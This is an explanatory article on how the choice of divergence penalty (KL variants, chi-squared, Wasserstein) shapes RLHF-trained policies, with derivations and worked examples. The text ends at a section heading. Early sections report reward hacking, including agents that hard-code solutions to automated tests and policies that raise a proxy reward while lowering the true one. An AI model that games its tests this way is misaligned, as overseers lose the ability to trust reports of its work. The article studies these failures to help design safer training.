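# How the choice of divergence measure shapes the behavior of regularized AI systems

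## What does it mean to keep an AI system close to a reference?

Regularization adds a term to a training objective to penalize unwanted kinds of solutions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, the penalty often grows as the system's behavior moves further from that of a trusted reference. Developers routinely train chatbots this way, and researchers have proposed related penalties for agents that might damage their surroundings. Probability theory offers many ways to measure how far apart two behaviors are, and two systems trained on the same reward with different measures can behave differently.

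### Policies, rewards and RLHF

A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt x, the action is an entire response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y.

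The thermostat's reward captures what its owner wants almost exactly, but few rewards do. Designers usually train on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rise and fall together under ordinary driving. When training maximized speed alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its level under ordinary driving.

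This outcome is called reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. It remains common in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes agents that hard-code solutions to the automated tests meant to check their work. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

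Chatbot developers build their proxy from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of several responses to a prompt is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this model, if one response's reward is one point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly.

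The reward model is only a fitted guess at human judgment, so developers hold the policy near the model from which reinforcement learning started. That model is the reference policy, π_ref. The training objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's own responses, D is some measure of distance and β, the regularization strength, sets the price of each unit of distance. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. In most RLHF implementations as of 2026, according to Lambert, D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's responses of log(π/π_ref). The same objective accepts other choices of D, and those choices are the subject here.

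KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At β = 0.1, a policy 10 nats from its reference loses one point of reward to the penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled their reward so that one point was one standard deviation across the reference model's responses. A policy at that distance would therefore have to beat the average reference response by more than a standard deviation to score higher after the penalty. They also found that runs with the same β could finish at different distances, so in some experiments they set a target distance and adjusted β by at most 2% per update until the policy settled there. The target was 10 nats for a model that wrote cheerful text and 6 for one that wrote vivid descriptions.

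### Why designers want closeness

The simplest reason to keep a language model close to a reference is to keep its output fluent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, and removed the KL penalty for comparison. Without the penalty, the model stopped writing coherent English and produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with about the same score. Of the three setups, only the KL penalty, which kept the model close to a model of ordinary prose, kept the output readable. The researchers treated the penalty as part of the task's definition. They asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

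A coding error in the same project showed that a model can stay fluent while behaving badly. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that kept the model close to natural language while training it toward the lowest human ratings. Raters had been instructed to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only such text, in fluent prose, even when the prompt was innocent.

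A second purpose of staying close to the reference is to keep the policy where the learned reward correlates with the true one. A reward model learns from samples of the reference policy's behavior, and nobody has checked its scores elsewhere. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual failure in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. Sparse data force the reward model to extrapolate, the policy moves into regions where the model extrapolates badly, and proxy scores rise while real performance falls. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. This definition of a proxy allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely or never goes. They say reward hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

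It follows that closeness gives little protection against errors in the reward that already lie within the reference's ordinary range. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues show this. With the KL penalty in place, the main models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and human raters preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick check on accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so reinforcement learning had only to make a familiar habit more frequent. (The copying did have a merit: copied sentences were usually true.)

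The third purpose is to limit side effects. A reward usually covers only the task. For example, a robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room earns the same amount whether it steers round a vase or knocks it over. No designer can list everything the agent should leave alone, so some researchers penalize it for any change to the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing.

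### Two families of distance

Most of the measures in use with language models are f-divergences, a class that Ali and Silvey and, separately, Csiszár introduced. They depend only on the density ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y), which is how many times likelier a response is under the trained policy than under the reference. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the density ratio of each response, and average under the reference:

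D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[f(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Density ratios average to 1 under the reference because π's probabilities sum to 1. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so D_f is at least f(1), which is zero. If f is strictly convex at 1, D_f is zero only when the two policies are identical. The choice of f determines how heavily the divergence penalizes making a response more or less likely.

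| Divergence | f(u) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | Average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses |
| Forward KL | −log u | Average of log(π_ref/π) over the reference's responses |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | KL from each policy to their even mixture, summed |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | Half the sum of absolute differences in probability |
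| Chi-squared (χ²) | ½(u − 1)² | Half the average squared gap between u and 1, under the reference |

The definition averages under the reference, while reverse KL, in the first row, averages under the policy. The two are consistent because multiplying a reference probability by the factor u in u log u, which is π/π_ref, gives the policy's probability. Papers also scale some divergences differently. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) both define χ² without the ½, and the latter also omits it from total variation. Doubling a divergence has the same effect as doubling β, so the difference matters only when comparing values of β across papers.

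Some of these measures bound others, but only in one direction. Sason and Verdú collect inequalities showing that, in the table's conventions, reverse KL is at most log(1 + 2χ²) and twice the square of total variation is at most reverse KL. A policy with a small χ² divergence therefore has a small reverse KL, and one with a small reverse KL has a small total variation. The converses do not hold. For example, suppose a policy gives probability 0.001 to a long string of gibberish whose probability under the reference is e^(−10,000), and otherwise copies the reference. Total variation is only 0.001, but reverse KL is about 10 nats.

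No f-divergence takes any account of what the responses mean. Shuffle the labels on the outcomes, in the same way for both policies, and every value in the table stays the same. The Wasserstein distance differs in this respect. It starts from a cost c(y, y′) for each pair of outcomes, which the designer chooses, and asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between outcomes:

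W(π, π_ref) = min over P of Σ P(y, y′) · c(y, y′)

Here P(y, y′) is the amount of probability that a plan moves from y to y′, and the minimum is over all plans that turn π into π_ref. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) motivates the measure with a model that has to name the small cat in a picture. The reference answers "cat", one new policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". The KL divergence is infinite for both new policies and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both, although "kitten" is clearly closer in meaning to "cat". With costs that reflect meaning, the Wasserstein distance is smaller for "kitten".

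### What the distance compares

Measuring the distance between two policies also requires choosing what to compare. RLHF compares action probabilities, which are how likely each policy is to give each response (or each next token, the word fragment from which models build text). This is enough for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the response ends the episode and doesn't influence the next prompt.

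When an agent takes many actions in a row, each action affects the situations it faces next, so small differences in its actions can lead it to states the reference never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the divergence to occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less. The formulas are the same as before, except that they compare visits instead of responses.

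Penalties on side effects measure changes in what the agent could still reach or achieve. Relative reachability penalizes an agent when its actions make states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. The attainable utility penalty grows when the agent's actions raise or lower the amount of various other rewards it could obtain if it tried. The reference for these penalties is a state of the world or a course of events, so an agent could behave quite unlike any existing policy and still incur very little penalty.

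### A comparison by hand

In a softened version of the cat example, the picture shows a cat on a table and the model must answer in one word. The reference assigns probability 0.50 to "cat", 0.10 to "kitten" and 0.40 to "table". Policy A shifts probability from "table" to "cat", giving 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 in the same order. Policy B moves half of the probability of "cat" to "kitten", giving 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40.

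For policy A the density ratios are 1.6, 1 and 0.25. "Kitten" has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to any of the divergences, which leaves two terms in each sum:

- Reverse KL: 0.80 × ln 1.6 + 0.10 × ln 0.25 = 0.376 − 0.139 = 0.237
- Forward KL: 0.50 × ln(1/1.6) + 0.40 × ln 4 = −0.235 + 0.555 = 0.320
- χ²: ½ × (0.50 × 0.6² + 0.40 × 0.75²) = ½ × (0.180 + 0.225) = 0.203

For the Wasserstein distance, we set the distance between "cat" and "kitten" to 0.2 and the distance from either animal to "table" to 1. The shortest way to turn policy A back into the reference is to move 0.30 of probability from "cat" to "table", which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.30. We calculate the remaining entries in the table the same way for policy B, whose density ratios are 0.5, 3.5 and 1.

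| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.237 | 0.265 | A |
| Forward KL | 0.320 | 0.221 | B |
| χ² | 0.203 | 0.375 | A |
| Wasserstein | 0.300 | 0.050 | B |

Policy A seldom gives "table", an answer that the reference gives 40% of the time. Forward KL averages over the reference's answers, so "table" alone contributes 0.555 to policy A's total. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers, so "table" has little weight in it. Policy B gives "kitten", a rare answer under the reference, 3.5 times as often as the reference does. The square in χ² amplifies this increase, and "kitten" accounts for 0.313 of policy B's 0.375. The Wasserstein distance is small for policy B because the probability moved only a short way, from one word for the animal to another.

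That last result depends on the costs. A veterinary clinic might consider confusing a kitten with an adult cat worse than naming the furniture. If it set the cost of that swap above 1.2, policy B would become the more distant of the two. The f-divergences have no such costs to set, so the designer cannot use them to specify which mistakes matter.

If the two policies earned the same average reward, the objective with a reverse KL or χ² penalty would favor policy A at any positive β, and the objective with a forward KL penalty, or a Wasserstein penalty at the original costs, would favor policy B. The gap between reverse and forward KL can also be much wider than in this example. If policy A never answered "table" and answered "cat" instead, its reverse KL would rise only to 0.53, but its forward KL would be infinite.

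## Which policy is optimal under each divergence?

For any f-divergence with a strictly convex f, exactly one policy maximizes E[R] − βD_f, and a short derivation gives its formula. Training a language model only approximates that policy, but the formula shows which behavior a penalty favors, separate from how well any algorithm optimizes the objective.

### The general solution

Fix one prompt, and suppose that it has finitely many possible responses, each with some probability under the reference. The problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximize

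Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

while summing to 1 and never falling below zero. The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price on each constraint. Let λ be the price on the sum, and μ(y) ≥ 0 the price on keeping π(y) from going negative. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β f′(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0

Here u(y) is the density ratio and f′ is the slope of f. (On differentiation, the π_ref in front of f cancels the one inside it.) The method also requires μ(y)π(y) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness: a constraint has a price only where it binds. Every response that the policy still gives therefore has μ(y) = 0, which leaves

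f′(u(y)) = (R(y) − λ)/β

The left side is the marginal penalty for making a response more likely. The right side is how far the response's reward exceeds a threshold λ shared by all responses, in units of β. Since f is strictly convex, f′ increases with u, so we can invert it to find u. The threshold is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives this solution in general form and shows that it is unique.

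Because a response's density ratio depends only on its reward, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point this out for both KL penalties in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If a common correct answer and a rare correct answer earn the same reward, the rare one remains less likely by the same factor, whatever the value of β.

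### The formula for each divergence

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, so u = exp((R − λ)/β − 1). The part that contains λ is the same for every response, and it has to make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u. GX-Chen and colleagues write the threshold as Λ, and the solution is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

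Λ must be above the highest reward, since otherwise some probability would be negative or infinite. It has no general closed form, but the probabilities all shrink as Λ rises, so a computer can quickly find the value at which they sum to 1.

For χ², f′(u) = u − 1, so u = 1 + (R − λ)/β. This is negative for any response whose reward is more than β below λ. A probability cannot be negative, so the constraint binds there and the response gets probability zero:

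π*(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (R(y) − λ)/β)

| Divergence | f′(u) | Optimal density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | exp(R/β)/Z |
| Forward KL | −1/u | β/(Λ − R) |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/(2 exp((λ − R)/β) − 1) |
| χ² | u − 1 | max(0, 1 + (R − λ)/β) |

Wang and colleagues first write the optimum for every f-divergence with a normalizing constant dividing the whole expression. This form is correct only for reverse KL, where subtracting λ inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. For the other divergences, λ must stay inside the function, as it does in the version they use later.

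Latham and Moharrami also give a family of divergences, indexed by a number α, whose optimal density ratio is (1 + (α − 1)(R − λ)/β) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Setting α = 2 gives χ², letting α approach 1 gives reverse KL, and letting it approach 0 gives forward KL. A higher α makes the density ratio grow more slowly at high rewards. When α is above 1, the ratio is also zero for the worst responses.

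### How fast the density ratio can grow

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the density ratios of two responses differ by a factor of exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the gap between their rewards, so the factor is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Smaller values of β are common. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the factor for β = 0.001, where a reward gap of only 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference.

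Under χ², the density ratio grows only linearly with the reward. Averaging the formula under the reference shows that λ is at least the reference's average reward, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as it was under the reference.

Forward KL has no such cap. Its ratio, β/(Λ − R), grows without limit as Λ approaches the top reward, and Λ is as close to the top reward as needed for the probabilities to sum to 1. The only limit on the ratio is that a probability cannot exceed 1.

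### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.1. The reference policy almost never gives the response with the highest reward.

Under reverse KL, the optimal policy weights each reference probability by exp(R/β). The weighted values are 0.50, 0.49 × e⁵ = 72.7 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220.3. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 293.5, gives the policy's probabilities.

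For forward KL, Λ has to solve

0.050/Λ + 0.049/(Λ − 0.5) + 0.001/(Λ − 1) = 1

The solution is Λ ≈ 1.00117, barely above the top reward. The three terms are the three probabilities.

Under χ², the optimal policy gives the first response zero probability. The probabilities of the other two must then sum to 1, so 0.49 × (6 − 10λ) + 0.01 × (11 − 10λ) = 1, which gives λ = 0.41 and density ratios of 1.9 and 6.9. The first response gets zero because its ratio at this λ would otherwise be 1 − 4.1 = −3.1.

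| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.255 |
| Reverse KL | 0.002 | 0.248 | 0.751 | 0.874 |
| Forward KL | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.852 | 0.901 |
| χ² | 0 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.535 |

Under both KL penalties, the third response dominates, even though the reference rarely gives it. Under χ², it becomes 6.9 times likelier but still accounts for only 7% of answers, and the policy mostly gives the better of the two responses that were common under the reference. Forward KL puts the most weight on the rare third response, although people often describe it as the penalty that preserves variety. It does keep the worthless first response at 5%, while reverse KL nearly removes it.

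The optimal policies under the two KL penalties differ more when the third response is rarer. If its reference probability falls to one in a million and the second response gains the difference, the third response's optimal probability is about 0.0003 under reverse KL and 0.000007 under χ², but still about 0.85 under forward KL. At β = 0.1, the other two responses can have at most about 15% of the probability between them, even with Λ at the top reward, so the third gets the rest however rare it is under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a forward KL optimum can even give probability to a response that the reference never produces, if that response's reward is high enough.

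Under reverse KL, β determines how much extra reward a response needs to make up for being rare under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses are equally likely when the gap in their rewards equals β times the gap in their log reference probabilities. In the example, this happens for the second and third responses at β = 0.5/ln 49 ≈ 0.128. The more common response is more likely above that value, and the rarer one is more likely below it.

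### If the top reward is a mistake

Suppose the reward model is wrong about the third response, whose true reward is 0, and right about the other two. The reference's true average reward is 0.245. The reverse KL policy lowers it to 0.124 and the forward KL policy to 0.049, although both score far higher than the reference on the proxy reward. Both are reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The χ² policy raises the true average reward to 0.466.

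A different mistake would reverse the order. If the reward of 1 were right and the second response were worthless, the true averages would be 0.852 for forward KL, 0.751 for reverse KL and 0.069 for χ². A χ² penalty limits the harm from errors on responses that the reference rarely gives. It does little to prevent harm from an error on a common response, which can dominate when its density ratio rises only from 1 to 1.9.

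### Why equal β is not equal pressure

The example so far compares the penalties at the same β, which favors χ² if the top reward is wrong. Using the same β is fair for small departures from the reference, because all three functions have the same curvature at u = 1 (if χ² includes the ½). When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, all three optimal density ratios are close to 1 + (R − average R)/β. At β = 5, all three penalties give the example's responses probabilities of about 0.47, 0.51 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, the departures are large, and the sizes of the three penalties are very different.

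The mismatch is worse for Jensen–Shannon and total variation because they are bounded. Jensen–Shannon divergence, as defined here, never exceeds 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), so at β = 0.1 the penalty is at most 0.14. A large enough reward advantage can outweigh that penalty. In the example, the third response gets 99.7% of the probability.

A fairer comparison tunes β for each divergence. For example, we can choose values that give every policy the same proxy reward, then compare true rewards. The table does this for a proxy reward of 0.535, which the χ² policy reached at β = 0.1, again assuming that the third response is worthless.

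| Penalty | True reward at β = 0.1 | β after matching | Third response after matching | True reward after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.124 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.384 |
| Forward KL | 0.049 | 0.481 | 0.306 | 0.229 |
| χ² | 0.466 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.466 |

The order stays the same, but the gap between reverse KL and χ² shrinks by about three-quarters, and the reverse KL policy now beats the reference. Choosing β separately for each divergence to maximize the true reward gives 0.480 for χ², 0.388 for reverse KL and 0.300 for forward KL, all better than the reference. In this example the choice of divergence matters, but a poor choice of β can lower the true reward more.

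### The reverse KL optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The reverse KL formula has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes π_ref as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood, which makes the optimal policy the posterior. In the three-response example, the prior odds of the third response to the second are 1 to 49. The gap of 0.5 in their rewards multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the posterior odds are about 3 to 1 in favor of the third response.

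If R is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being inoffensive. A developer could sample from it without training, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp(R), which is the probability that it is inoffensive.

The same algebra gives a second proof of the formula. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective turns it into

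E[R] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective means bringing π as close as possible to π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that they cannot sample from directly. Korbak and colleagues use it to explain why the penalized model stays fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also value separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation, since either step can produce a bad result.

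This reading justifies the penalty only to the extent that the reference is a sensible prior and the reward is sound evidence. An error in the reward model enters exp(R/β) as if it were evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' observation that reward during RLHF rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. The optimal policies for different large values of β do follow this pattern (the gain in reward is about V/β and the divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference), but training at a single β need not pass through those policies.

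Forward KL and χ² can't be interpreted this way. Under reverse KL, the odds between two responses depend only on those responses' rewards and prior probabilities. Under forward KL and χ², the odds also depend on the threshold, which in turn depends on the rewards of every other response.

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues derive the optimal policy for several reference models in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025). With a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties, the usual formula holds, and the prior is the references' weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. A response is therefore ruled out if any single reference gives it zero probability. With forward KL, the ordinary weighted average of the references replaces π_ref, so a response remains available as long as at least one reference gives it nonzero probability.

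### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formulas also work backward. Taking logarithms of the reverse KL optimum and rearranging gives

R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is hard to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts human choices from the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. For each preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, DPO minimizes

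−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

For example, suppose that at β = 0.1 the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response y_w and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers y_w. If people prefer it more often than that, further training widens the gap.

Wang and colleagues extend the method to other divergences and call the result f-DPO. Rearranging the general condition from the start of the derivation gives

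R(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ − μ(y)

The threshold λ cancels between two responses, as β log Z did. The term μ(y) varies by response, so it cancels only if it is zero for all of them. Wang and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that f′ be invertible and undefined at zero (0 ∉ dom f′). For both KL divergences and for Jensen–Shannon, f′ falls to minus infinity as the density ratio approaches zero. Slightly raising the probability of a response that is close to zero then lowers the penalty by more than any finite loss of reward, so the optimal policy never drops a response completely. The implied reward, up to a constant, is −β π_ref/π for forward KL and β log(2π/(π + π_ref)) for Jensen–Shannon.

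χ² fails the test because its slope at zero is only −1. In the three-response example the first response had probability zero, and putting that into the formula without μ gives it a reward of 0.41 − 0.1 = 0.31 instead of 0. Its gap to the second response shrinks from 0.5 to 0.19, and the predicted chance that people prefer the second falls from 62% to 55%. Once a response is at zero, the policy retains no record of how bad it was.

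Total variation has a finite slope at zero too, and its slope takes only two values, −½ below a density ratio of 1 and +½ above it. The optimal policy moves all the probability of any response that falls more than β short of the top reward onto the top response, and leaves the others alone. Such a policy cannot reveal whether a response fell short by a little or a lot. (The Wasserstein distance is outside this scheme altogether, because its penalty does not split into a separate term for each response.)

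In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) find that if f′ has a limit at zero, the f-DPO loss follows from the penalized objective if and only if that limit is minus infinity. This holds even when f is not convex. χ² alone fails the condition, but adding reverse KL to it, as χPO does, satisfies it. Pipano and colleagues propose the nonconvex function f(u) = ½(log u)². They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the model before training. After four passes through the data, the model trained with their loss won 51% of these comparisons, and the one trained with DPO won 35%. They used standard DPO settings, including β = 0.01, without tuning them for their own loss, so the result does not separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that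 of its strength. Wang and colleagues likewise used a single β, 0.1, when they tested their f-DPO variants on movie reviews.

Pipano and colleagues also show that a policy can minimize the DPO loss without being optimal for the original objective. The same loss follows from an objective that penalizes departures from the reference only on responses in the training data. The optimal policy for that objective cuts both the preferred and the rejected response to at most 1/e, or 37%, of their reference probability if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs. Preferred responses also lost probability in their DPO run. Of those that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under Pipano and colleagues' own loss.

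## Does reverse KL seek one mode and forward KL cover them all?

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, which is accurate for a simple model fitted to a fixed target distribution. Such a model concentrates on one mode, or peak, of the target when fitted with reverse KL and spreads over all of them when fitted with forward KL. Reward maximization with a language model doesn't meet these conditions, because the model is not simple and a penalty toward a reference does not make the reference its target. Many researchers still apply the description there and expect a forward KL penalty to keep a chatbot's answers varied.

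### One Gaussian and two peaks

*Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) has a typical example. The target is an even mixture of two narrow bell curves (Gaussians) centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is a single Gaussian with only a mean and a standard deviation to adjust, so it can match one peak or widen to cover both. The table gives the divergence from the target, in nats, for the best fit of each kind.

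| Fitted curve | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mean 3, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.69 | 900 |
| Broad: mean 0, standard deviation 3.0 | 179 | 2.7 |

Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples. Samples from the narrow curve almost never fall near −3, so its reverse KL is only ln 2 even though it misses half the target. About 90% of the broad curve's samples fall where the target has almost no density, which greatly increases its reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the target's samples. Half of these lie near −3, where the narrow curve has almost no density, so its forward KL is large.

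Both fits are bad, because no single Gaussian has two peaks. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows a similar figure and labels it "capacity mismatch". If the model were a mixture of two Gaussians, both divergences would fall to zero when the model matched the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a separate adjustable probability for every outcome and reproduces a target with several peaks under either divergence. They consider large pretrained models to be flexible in this way too.

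The textbook argument is still common in work on reinforcement learning. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for training diffusion models, claims that forward KL offers a guarantee of diversity that reverse KL cannot. It cites Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the forward KL to the target is below δ, no outcome's probability can be off by more than √(δ/2). A reverse KL below δ gives the same bound, because total variation, the distance in the inequality, is the same in both directions. The guarantee depends on getting the divergence close to zero, which a flexible model can do with either KL.

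### Matching a target and paying a penalty

In the Gaussian example, KL measures the distance to the distribution the model should reproduce, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures the distance to the reference, and optimizing the reward moves the policy away from that reference. The policy's target is the optimum π*, which depends on the reward, the reference, β and the type of penalty.

Training with a reverse KL penalty can be read as Bayesian inference. It minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to π*, the reference policy reweighted toward high rewards. If π* has two peaks of similar height, a flexible policy that reaches the optimum also has both peaks.

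A forward KL penalty has no such counterpart. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose that maximizing the objective amounted to minimizing the forward KL to some fixed target h. The two gradients would then have to agree for every policy, up to scale and a constant shared by all responses:

h(y)/π(y) ∝ R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) + c

Multiplying by π(y) gives h(y) ∝ β π_ref(y) + (R(y) + c) π(y). The supposedly fixed target contains the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy changes, unless every response has the same reward.

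*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) has a theorem that helps to identify what a forward KL penalty minimizes instead. A policy's shortfall from the best possible objective is a Bregman divergence, meaning the gap between a convex function (here the penalty) and its tangent at the optimum. For a reverse KL penalty, this works out to β times the reverse KL to π*. For a forward KL penalty, as long as π* stays within the reference's responses, it is

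β · E_ref[ρ − 1 − log ρ], where ρ = π(y)/π*(y)

Because of the logarithm, forward KL becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response that the reference can give. A forward KL penalty therefore forces the policy to cover all of the reference's responses, good or bad, though it may give some of them very little probability. In the final version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the regularizer determines both the shape of the target distribution and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. Calling reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering leaves out the target's shape.

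Training could minimize a true forward KL to π*. The gradient is the same as in ordinary supervised training on samples from π*, but those samples are usually too hard to draw. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that selecting a model's best responses and training on them approximates this. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blames the mode-seeking of reverse KL for the loss of variety in reasoning models and proposes matching a target distribution instead. This requires choosing a target as well as changing the direction of the penalty, and if the target has one peak, a flexible model will end up with one peak too.

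### Why the optimum often has one peak

For a reverse KL penalty, the optimal odds between any two responses are

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

The last term grows quickly as β shrinks. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. A reward model will easily score two good essays 0.1 apart, and the optimal policy would then, in practice, never write the lower-scoring one.

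*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse" because every response keeps a nonzero probability. This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ still counts as nonzero even though no one will ever sample it.

Tied rewards cause a different problem. Under either KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference, whatever the value of β. Ties are common when a program checks answers to mathematics problems, because every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Lowering β then makes wrong answers less likely, but a correct method that the reference rarely uses stays just as rare relative to other correct methods.

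If the better response is rarer under the reference model, β determines which response is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues construct a case with 100 possible tokens and two rewarding peaks. One earns 0.75 and has a reference probability of about 1.7%, and the other earns 1 and has about 0.26%. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and in their simulation the rare peak overtook the common one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Both peaks have substantial probability near that point. The common one is 1.3 times likelier at 0.15, and the rare one is 1.8 times likelier at 0.10. At β = 0.01, the rare one is ten billion times likelier. A reverse KL penalty can thus produce an optimum with two peaks, but only if β is large enough relative to the reward gap, and a large β also leaves more probability on poor responses.

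### A model that may answer 1 or 2

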